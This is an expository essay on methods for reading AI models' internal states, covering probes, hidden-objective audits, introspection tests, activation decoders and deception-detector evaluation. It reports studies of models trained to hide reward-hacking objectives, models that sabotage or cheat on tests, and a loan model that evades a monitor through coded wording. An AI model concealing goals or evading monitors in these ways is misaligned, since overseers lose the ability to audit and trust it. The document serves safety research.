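Williams takes much of his account of commitment and planning from the philosopher Michael Bratman. He expects some states to have several of the listed features and lack others, and he does not treat the list as a strict definition.

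The first candidates are function vectors, which Eric Todd and colleagues studied. If a prompt reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a language model can continue with "down" without being told to produce opposites. The researchers identified the parts of the attention mechanism that contributed most to success at such a task, averaged each part's output over many examples, and added the averages to get a function vector. When they added the vector for opposites to the model's activations while it processed the single word "common", the model produced "rare". Other vectors made it translate into Spanish or name capital cities.

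A function vector directs the model to do something, and it is abstract, since the same vector works for many words. But Williams points out that a model also activates these vectors while it is still reading the prompt, before it writes anything. At that stage, the vector may only describe what the examples have in common. Pretraining may also have preserved the vector because it helped to predict other people's text, and its effect on the model's own writing could be incidental. This second doubt is weaker for a model that developers have trained further on text it generated itself.

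Function vectors are good evidence that models represent tasks, but not that they have goals. A model with the vector for opposites gives a word's opposite when a prompt calls for it, but doesn't seek out chances to do so.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Williams's other candidates come from work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Its researchers replaced parts of the model with simpler components that imitate them, which made it easier to trace how one feature activates another. They found some features that promote a particular output and called them output features.

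In one test, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An output feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, so Claude did not wait until the end of the second line to look for a rhyme. The feature made the model more likely to finish with "rabbit" and also influenced the words leading up to it.

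This feature has more of the characteristics of an intention than a function vector does. It directs the model's output and concerns a word the model will not produce until some tokens later. Friedman and Duede say there is evidence that such representations reach at least ten tokens ahead. The model also plans, in that a feature for rhyming with "it" activates features for several suitable words, much as having a goal brings to mind ways of achieving it.

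The evidence for an intention is weakest on commitment. People who intend to spend a week's holiday in Denmark do not also intend to spend that week in Thailand, even if they would like to. In the model, however, features for "habit" and "grab it" were active at the same time as the one for "rabbit", and they also influenced the line. Because the program samples each token, the same prompt could produce "rabbit" on most runs and "habit" on others.

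Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a Plan B in mind and choose a way of carrying out Plan A that leaves Plan B open. That is true, but someone who plans a picnic and remembers a restaurant nearby has still chosen the picnic, and will go to the restaurant only if something goes wrong. Claude, by contrast, can end its line with "habit" just because of a random draw, even when nothing has gone wrong.

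An agent that writes out its reasoning might get some of the missing commitment from the text, because every token after "I will order from A" can depend on that sentence. The agent can still write that it has changed its mind.

The rabbit example shows a plan represented inside the model, but the plan lasted only one line and served the user's request for a rhyme. The method could still be valuable to the company. If an output feature for "A" were active before the agent started comparing the quotations, and shaped the comparison, the company would have evidence that the agent was writing towards a conclusion it had already reached, though it would not yet know why the agent had reached it.

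### Decoding plans in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied longer plans in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, where the model GPT-OSS-20B moved through mazes on a square grid. The model received a text map with one token for each square and chose one step at a time until it reached the goal square or ran out of moves.

A model that makes a mistake in such a maze may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be pursuing the goal with a false idea of where things are. To distinguish these explanations, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. A small neural network classified around 70% of the squares correctly, while a linear probe classified only 39% correctly on medium-sized grids. The reconstructed maps placed the model and the goal close to their true positions, usually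 within two steps, but showed little detail about the walls.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on each reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct on the reconstructed one. This is a clever use of internal evidence because the estimate of what the model believes doesn't come from the move it is meant to explain. But there are only four possible moves, and often more than one is good, so an inaccurate map will make some mistakes look sensible by chance. The reconstructed maps were also slightly worse than the real maze at predicting the model's moves overall. About 87% of its moves were among the best in the real maze, compared with 82.5% on the reconstructed maps.

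A second decoder predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. It output all ten at once, so it couldn't use its prediction of one move to work out the next. After the model had reasoned in writing, the decoder predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% for random guessing. Activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions of longer plans, but the decoder still got the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because a path across an open grid often repeats the same move several times in a row.

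The activations contain information about the maze and some information about a plan, but it is less clear that the model uses this information where the probes found it. The researchers replaced activations with ones from a maze in which the goal or the model was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain tokens. Replacing them in one layer at the tokens used for the probes had no effect.

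One of their behavioural tests, in which they added a key to some mazes, is more relevant to what the model wants. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always collected it. When there was no door and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its inefficient moves were steps towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. "Tendency" seems a more accurate word for this than "want", because the model reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs and usually left the key behind.

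The decoders recovered a coarse plan for reaching a goal that the prompt had set. To find a goal of the purchasing agent's own, researchers would need to decode something that stayed the same when the instructions changed.

### A model with a hidden objective

Another approach is to give a model a goal on purpose and see whether anyone can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden reward-hacking objective, then trained it to conceal the objective when people tried to get it to confess. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

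People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents took the place of the human teams. An agent could talk to the model, examine its internal states with interpretability tools, and search its training data by meaning. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and using a separate process to combine their findings raised this to 42%, partly because single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. Interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to success. These rates may be inflated, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents.

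In one published example, an agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. This tendency is a trait, and to infer an objective from traits, an auditor has to find something that explains many of them together and predicts new ones. An interpreter makes the same inference from behaviour, although internal evidence can suggest where to start. A correct answer shows that the auditor recognised what the researchers had put into the model, but not whether a single internal state produced all of the model's behaviour or training had left it with many separate habits.

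The company might find the experiment hard to copy. If it bought its agent from a developer, it probably has no access to the training data.

### Looking inside compared with asking

A single model is a small sample, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 for AuditBench. They started with Llama 3.3 70B and gave each model one of fourteen hidden behaviours. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behaviour had appeared. Because the models often confessed when asked, the researchers trained them further not to. One method rewarded evasive answers, and a stricter one also penalised confessions.

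The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model, and in each condition it could also use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue plain text, outside a conversation | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
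| Forcing the model to begin its answer with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three successful tools all work from outside the model. They helped only when another AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for them, and made no difference when the investigator had to write the prompts itself.

Tools that read or changed activations did less well. They raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% against models that had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training, but made it slightly less successful than conversation alone against models with the tougher training. Shifting activations towards honesty hurt the results because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort following these up. A confession that follows such an intervention therefore needs checking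 as much as a denial does.

In some cases, internal evidence made a large difference. One model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI but otherwise behaved normally. The investigator discovered this in one run out of sixteen with conversation alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. But forced openings and plain text each succeeded in fifteen. None of the internal tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the investigator let this model write the user's message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

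The results don't show that activations contain less evidence than conversation, because the investigator sometimes failed to understand a useful clue that a tool displayed, and a better investigator might have done more with it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder displayed features about the format of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

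Most of the fourteen behaviours are traits, such as flattering the user or becoming more excited as a conversation goes on. A few are closer to goals. One model steers conversations towards making users emotionally attached to it, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. But the investigator only had to describe the behaviour, not show that the model would find another way to reach the same end if the usual one was blocked. The models also had instructions to act as a fictional AI system called PRISM-4, so what the investigator found may belong to that persona.

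Conversation may have worked well partly because these models still talked about what they favoured. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases about race, gender and age. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often an auditor discovered it through conversation alone (correlation 0.79). An agent that favoured A but never mentioned it would be much harder to detect this way.

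In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person working with an auditing agent could identify models trained to sabotage Anthropic. The person and the agent caught all three saboteurs and did not flag either of two harmless models. Sabotage is closer to a goal than flattery is, since it can take many forms. But the researchers had not trained these models to hide what they were doing, so the result is only weak evidence that an audit would catch an agent that conceals its preference for A.

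Researchers also planted the behaviour in all these models through narrow training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can depend heavily on how a model was trained, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with ones that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues explain why planted behaviours may be easier to find, citing evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small and recognisable part of a model's representations. Deliberately training the purchasing agent to favour A might leave that kind of trace, but the preference might not be concentrated in one part of the model if it grew out of thousands of unrelated examples in which well-known companies turned out to be reliable.

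## Reports that depend on internal states: introspection and activation decoders

An auditor searching a whole network for a preference may not know what to look for, and would find it much easier to read a written description of it. The auditor can ask the agent to describe its own internal state, or train a second language model, called an activation decoder, to describe the agent's activations. Both methods produce fluent text, but language models also write fluently about motives they have no information about. The description is useful only if it carries information from the internal state that a careful reader couldn't get from the visible text.

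### Privileged access

People seem to have privileged access to their own minds. You can know that you have a headache without observing your own behaviour, while everyone else has to go by what you do and say. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Can LLMs Introspect?* On their account, a report shows privileged access only if it depends on features of the model's internal states that nobody could recover from the input alone. "Nobody" here has to mean nobody without the model, because anyone with a copy of it could calculate its activations from the input.

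*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour better than another model can. The researchers fine-tuned models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations, for example whether their answer to a certain prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model on the first one's answers to make the same predictions. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the second model did, and their predictions stayed accurate after the researchers deliberately changed the models' behaviour. However, this worked only on simple tasks.

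Singh and colleagues point out that a model could predict its own behaviour by running through the imaginary situation and seeing what it does, much as people can find out whether a joke amuses them by telling it to themselves. That would be privileged access, but the model wouldn't have to represent any of its own states. The company could still use this ability to ask its purchasing agent what it would order if supplier B cut its price by 10%, but the prediction wouldn't explain the choice.

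Models that have had no such training do worse. In 2025, Song and colleagues asked 21 open models about grammar and about which word was likely to come next, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the same text. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of another model with nearly identical knowledge. In a second paper, Song and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, under which introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. They asked models about their temperature, the setting that controls how random their sampling is. A model might guess from its own odd phrasing that its temperature is high, but anyone else who read the text could make the same guess.

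The same problem affects another result from Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. They measured how strongly an answer such as Paris is present in a model's activations, which they called its dominance. They showed models examples labelled with one of three levels of dominance, then asked them to predict the level for new examples. For the true answer, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had some access to their own states. Singh and colleagues then gave a linear probe only the starting vectors of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", which are the same in every text. The probe was right 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma. The models may therefore have been judging something simple about the names, such as how common they are.

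### Describing a disposition learned in training

The company is more interested in lasting preferences than in momentary states. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. Some models learned to make risky financial choices, and others to write code with security flaws. When the researchers asked the models about themselves, with no examples in the prompt, the models often described what they had learned, for example by saying that the code they wrote was insecure.

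A reader of the prompt couldn't have known this, so the information must have come from the weights. But the disposition itself may not have caused the description. Training on hundreds of risky choices might separately teach the model to choose risky options and to use words like "bold" when describing itself. Later training could remove one habit and leave the other. A researcher could test this by weakening the habit of choosing risky options and asking the model again. If it still called itself bold, its description did not depend on that habit.

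In a more precise experiment described by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to weigh several features when making a choice, using randomly generated weights. The models then reported those weights accurately. Random weights are a good control because a model couldn't guess them from general knowledge. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing how they were making a decision.

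For the purchasing agent, stored self-knowledge could be almost as good as introspection. If fine-tuning had taught it to treat A's name as worth a 5% discount, the company would be glad to learn this from either source. The difference matters when the stored description is out of date, because the agent will then sincerely give a wrong answer.

### Detecting an injected concept

Researchers can test whether a state causes a report by changing the state and checking whether the report changes. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey computed a vector for a concept such as "dust" by recording the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average activations for other words. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into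 its mind and would do so on some trials. Lindsey then added the vector to the model's activations and asked whether it detected anything.

A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it detected an injected thought, named the concept correctly and wrote coherently. It also had to report the detection *before* mentioning the concept, since a model that has already written about dust can infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded about 20% of the time with the injection at the best strength and in the best layer, around two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

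Injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model also detected some random vectors, but they had to be much larger, and even then it detected only 9 out of 100. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

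At these rates, a denial is very weak evidence that no concept was injected. If there is a 50% chance that someone has injected a concept, and the model would detect it 20% of the time, a denial lowers the probability only to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. A positive report would be much stronger evidence. However, the prompt had told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognised the injected concept.

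In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an irrelevant word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that, which is closer to what an auditor would ask. Normally the model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the answer, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's account of its intention depended partly on its earlier activations. The experiment also shows that such an account can be wrong, because the model claimed an intention that a researcher had planted.

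### Noticing something odd

Other researchers have reproduced the detection of injected concepts in open-weight models, though the results depend heavily on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that Qwen 32B rarely reported an injection, even though its middle layers contained signs of having detected it. Giving the model a document explaining how it could introspect raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. In a related test on larger models, Qwen 72B reached 88.6% accuracy with such a document, but adding it reduced Llama 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Training has a larger effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a lightly fine-tuned model detected up to 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms.

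Singh and colleagues doubt that the untrained models are detecting their internal states at all. In Lindsey's design, every injected trial is also abnormal, so a model could succeed just by detecting that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, which left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

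They couldn't run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey studied, but the objection to treating detection alone as evidence of introspection is still strong. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded a certain size would detect many injections without representing anything about its own states. Singh and colleagues therefore require not only privileged access but also that the report come from a representation *of* the internal state. Lindsey has a similar requirement and says that the experiments provide only indirect evidence that it is met.

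The company can accept less than this. A smoke alarm is useful even though it doesn't represent its own sensor. But an alarm for abnormal states would not reveal an ordinary preference. If the agent has favoured A since it was trained, favouring A is its normal state, so nothing unusual happens inside it when A's quotation arrives.

### Training a model to read activations

An activation decoder doesn't depend on the agent's willingness or ability to describe itself. Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the task of answering questions about activations in ordinary language and called it LatentQA. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders for a much wider range of questions. Their method has four steps:

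1. Run the target model on a text and record its activations at one layer.
2. Give the decoder, which starts as a copy of the target, a prompt with a placeholder for each recorded activation, followed by a question.
3. As the decoder processes the prompt, add the recorded activations at the placeholders.
4. Compare the decoder's answer with the known answer and adjust its weights.

In the third step, a placeholder's own activation *h* and the recorded activation *v* are combined as

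h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector *h*. The formula rescales *v* to the same length as *h*, so that activations from different layers have a similar effect.

Training a decoder needs questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples. In some, the target was given an instruction, such as "talk like a pirate", and the decoder had to describe the assistant's tone. In others, the decoder had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement was true. In the rest, it had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones the activations came from.

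They tested the decoders on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. For example, some models gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never said it. The decoder had not been trained on any of these models, and the word did not appear in the text, but the decoder still named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal states. On a task where a model secretly followed a coded instruction, the decoder scored 59%, compared with 52%. These tests are good evidence that decoders can extract information beyond the visible text, though a method that used only prompts did better on one of the three secrets.

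Auditors should phrase questions to a decoder carefully. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked a decoder whether a model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment, then swapped the two options and averaged the results, because their order could affect the answer. The answers also come with no indication of confidence, and they can be vague. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. A concept may also be present even if the decoder doesn't mention it, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned decoders with blind spots for particular concepts.

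### Reading the state or reconstructing the input

A decoder can answer correctly without learning more about the target model than the text already reveals. Suppose the target model reads "United States" and the decoder is asked to name the currency. The activations may encode only the words "United States", and the decoder, also a language model, can supply "dollar" from its own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using six kinds of factual question from earlier evaluations of decoders. On Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder trained on LatentQA was right 64% of the time on average, and so was the same language model when given only the text and the question. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answered the questions from the reconstruction.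 On questions about currencies, this method and the decoder both scored 79%.

These questions could not show whether the decoder was reading the target's knowledge, so Li and colleagues invented people and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. The decoder had never heard of them:

| Biographies the target had learned | Decoder's accuracy on country of origin |
|---|---|
| Details fit the stereotypes associated with each name | 72% |
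| The same details, shuffled among the names | 3% |
| Names and details both made up | 0% |

The decoder was evidently guessing from the names. It could also attribute its own knowledge to the target. When Li and colleagues taught a decoder about invented people unknown to the target, the decoder still named their favourite food correctly 45% of the time.

The decoder in these tests had the narrower LatentQA training. Karvonen and colleagues report that their more broadly trained decoders can recover biographical facts that fine-tuning has put into a target, so the zero in the table is not a limit on the whole method. But if a decoder reports that the agent thinks A is reliable, the company would have to check whether this came from the agent's activations or from what the decoder learned about A in its own training. It could change the suppliers' names to ones that neither model has seen,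 or give the same question and text to a model without the activations.

### A translator or a simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described a deeper version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief stole the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the people watching would believe the diamond was safe, but the system might have represented the theft in order to predict the footage. Christiano et al. wanted to train a "reporter" that could use the system's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

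People can train the reporter only on cases where they think they know the answer. If they are right about those cases, two very different reporters would give the same answers. A *direct translator* puts into words what the system represents as true. A *human simulator* gives the answer that a person who saw the same evidence would give. The training data therefore can't determine which of the two the process will produce. Their answers differ only when the system has information that people have missed, which is when a reporter is needed.

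Mistakes in the training data make it more likely that training produces a human simulator. Suppose the company labels 1,000 past purchases according to which supplier was cheapest, and 20 labels are wrong because its auditors overlooked a delivery charge. If the agent noticed every charge, a direct translator's answers would differ from those 20 labels, while a human simulator's would match all 1,000. Training would favour the simulator, and the company would end up with a decoder that repeats its auditors' mistakes.

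One possible remedy is to prefer the simpler reporter, since translating should take less work than simulating a person. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described cases in which this and several other proposals could fail. Preferring simplicity could fail if the system's concepts are very different from ours, because translation may then be the more complicated task. They were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, so their argument doesn't show that real decoders become simulators. The risk does apply to Karvonen and colleagues' training, however, because people supplied the labels for whether statements were true.

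### Describing activations without questions

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs no such labels for most of its training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A *verbalizer* turns an activation *h* into a description *z*, and a *reconstructor* turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

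‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns to guess activations from the descriptions, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward for descriptions that make the guesses more accurate. The reconstruction score is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if its guesses are perfect. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In early experiments, some unprepared verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as their scores improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they ask to imagine what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". They admit that this steers what the verbalizer says. Its descriptions may sound like reports of thoughts partly because it learned from another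 model's guesses about thoughts.

A description that copied the input text would also earn a high reward, because the reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's lower layers and could compute the activation by processing the same text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some copying, but many texts were too long to copy in full because descriptions were limited to about 500 tokens.

A larger problem is that many of the details are false. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, evaluated four autoencoders that Anthropic released. A reader who saw only the descriptions could pick the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time, yet the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the descriptions' claims. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the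 description gave other names, including Kristopher Ellis. The description correctly conveys that the text is about someone's real name, which may be enough to help the reconstructor.

Some of the unsupported claims could still be true of the model, because anything a decoder reveals beyond the visible text will lack support in that text. Invented names are clearly not examples of this, but the 75% figure overstates how many claims are known to be false. The two studies also found different trends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved.

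Lek and colleagues also show that true information in a description can leave the reward unchanged. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and the description is "horizontal". This rules out up and down, but the reconstructor has to guess a single direction. Because right and left are still equally likely, its average squared error is 2 whichever direction it guesses, the same as with no description. Their alternative method also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, so that ruling out directions helps. This method slowed the growth in unsupported claims.

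### What the descriptions add to the transcript

The best evidence that these descriptions carry information from inside a model comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". So they suspected the training data, where they found prompts translated into English next to answers left in the original language. A person reading only the message probably would not have guessed this.

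Editing a description of a model's activations can also show whether the model uses the information in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of its activations and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's activations made it give odd numbers much more often. The edit mentioned the reward and not the answer, so it probably changed what the model believed it would be rewarded for.

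The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of its responses had a description that indicated this suspicion, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced it. In ordinary coding sessions, the rate was 4%. The rate rose when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested and fell when they weakened it. It also tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track the suspicion, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is in a test.

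Descriptions are less reliable as explanations of behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can help the reconstructor identify which state the model is in without correctly stating what the state does. For example, if the description is "comparing two quotations, and hoping that A wins", the words about quotations might be enough to identify the activation, in which case the reward would do little to correct a mistake about hoping. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) likewise found that reconstructing activations better doesn't always mean reconstructing behaviour better.

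*Would this change your answer?* tested whether descriptions of a model's internal states help predict its behaviour better than the visible text alone. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. They collected many such cases and asked another model to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. It did no better with an activation decoder, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they identified the feature as the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

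This result is consistent with the successes with secret words and hidden objectives. In those tests, fine-tuning had put something into the model that the transcript left out, whereas a capable reader can already learn a lot about ordinary behaviour from the transcript. A purchasing agent with a concealed preference for A would be more like the models in those tests, so a decoder might help to find the preference even if it couldn't explain a normal order.

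Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, takes a simpler approach that doesn't rely on a second model to write the description. Its "Jacobian lens" estimates which words an activation makes the target more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The derivative measures how much the activations in the last layer change after a tiny change in *h*, and the average covers a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token. During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" scored highly although the model hadn't written them. Removing the corresponding representations could bring out bad behaviour that the model hadn't otherwise shown, which is evidence that the model uses those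 representations. The lens gives only a list of words, so it can't produce a made-up explanation, but the auditor has to work out how words such as "A", "cheapest" and "secretly" fit together.

### Thought logging

The thought logging that Chalmers proposes, a running record of all of an AI system's most relevant attitudes, is a more ambitious goal. Each entry would need at least a time, an attitude and a proposition, and a credence would also need a number. For an agent that reads other people's emails, it would help to record whose attitude it is. A log of one purchase might include these invented entries:

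| Time | Holder | Attitude | Proposition | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the second quotation | The agent | Credence | A's price is the lowest | 0.9 |
| While checking the budget | The agent | Supposition | The company orders from B | None |
| After an email from A | A's sales staff | Desire | A gets the contract | Unknown |
| Before the recommendation | The agent | Desire | A gets the contract | Stronger than its desire to save money |

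With a log like this, the company could tell an honest recommendation from a biased one. Chalmers regards such a log as a long-term project on which partial progress is possible. Present methods can fill in only parts of a row. A truth probe gives a number for a proposition that someone has already chosen. The Jacobian lens supplies concepts without combining them into propositions. A natural language autoencoder writes whole sentences, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust the general themes more than the details, so it may not reliably distinguish "A is the cheapest" from "B is the cheapest".

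The attitude column is even harder to fill in. Training an autoencoder to reconstruct activations teaches it to distinguish a desire from a supposition only if the two produce activations that need different descriptions. An auditor could ask a question-answering decoder whether the agent *wants* A to win, but training the decoder to answer would require the same reliable labels that we lack for goal probes.

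Keeping a complete log would also take a lot of compute. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Even a complete record of activations would miss dormant attitudes. For example, a preference for A that affected only close decisions might not appear in the log of a purchase where A had no chance of being chosen.

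## Whether methods that read internal states escape the circle

Suppose a developer offers the company a detector that reads the purchasing agent's activations and raises an alarm when the agent is being deceptive. The developer reports that it is right 95% of the time. To get that figure, someone had to test the detector on a set of recommendations and decide which ones were deceptive. If they decided by studying what the agent said and did, the detector may do little more than reproduce their judgements of the agent.

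This is the circle of validation. It leads to a charge against every method that reads beliefs or deception from internal states:

1. We should trust such a detector only if someone has checked it on cases where they know the right answer.
2. The right answer depends on what the model believed and, for deception, on what it wanted.
3. People find this out by interpreting the model's behaviour.
4. To interpret behaviour, they have to make assumptions about the model's beliefs, its desires and the meanings of its words.
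5. So the check on the detector is only as good as the assumptions that the detector was supposed to replace.

Premise 1 is slightly too strong. An engineer can trust a new kind of thermometer before testing it, because the physics behind it is well understood. Nobody understands language models that well, so for now the labelled cases matter. Premise 2 follows from what the words mean, and premise 4 is the circle of evidence. Premise 3 is the most open to challenge, because labels might come from somewhere other than the model's behaviour.

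The harm done by bad labels depends on the kind of mistake. If tired labellers make mistakes at random, every detector's score drops, but the best detector will still tend to score highest. If they make the same mistake every time, such as calling all role-play lying, a detector that also makes that mistake will score highest.

### Examples that may not be deception

Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the labelled cases they need to evaluate such a detector. The three are most worried about strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They describe three ways an example can look like strategic deception when it isn't.

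Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a conditioned response. A dog that wants to play in the garden may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet. Its owner ends up with a false belief, but the dog may only have learned that whining opens the door. We could test this by watching what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. A bluffing poker player would change tactics, but a dog acting out of habit would probably carry on whining.

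The same doubt arises about a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. If it was a habit, even a perfect detector of planning would not flag the summaries, and a researcher who had labelled them "deceptive" would wrongly count this as the detector's error.

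The model may also be playing a part. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who guards a facility under the White House, and its instructions encourage it to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its ramrod posture in stage directions, then assured the president that all was well. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it very often said an AI safety researcher. A model that believes the scene is fiction may not intend to mislead anyone, even though its answer contradicts the facts it was given.

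Finally, a prompt that researchers intend as a reason to lie may instead change what the model believes. With no special instructions, Gemini says that it is Gemini. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told it in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, it said that it was Qwen. A test that compares answers across contexts, as MASK does, would count this as a lie.

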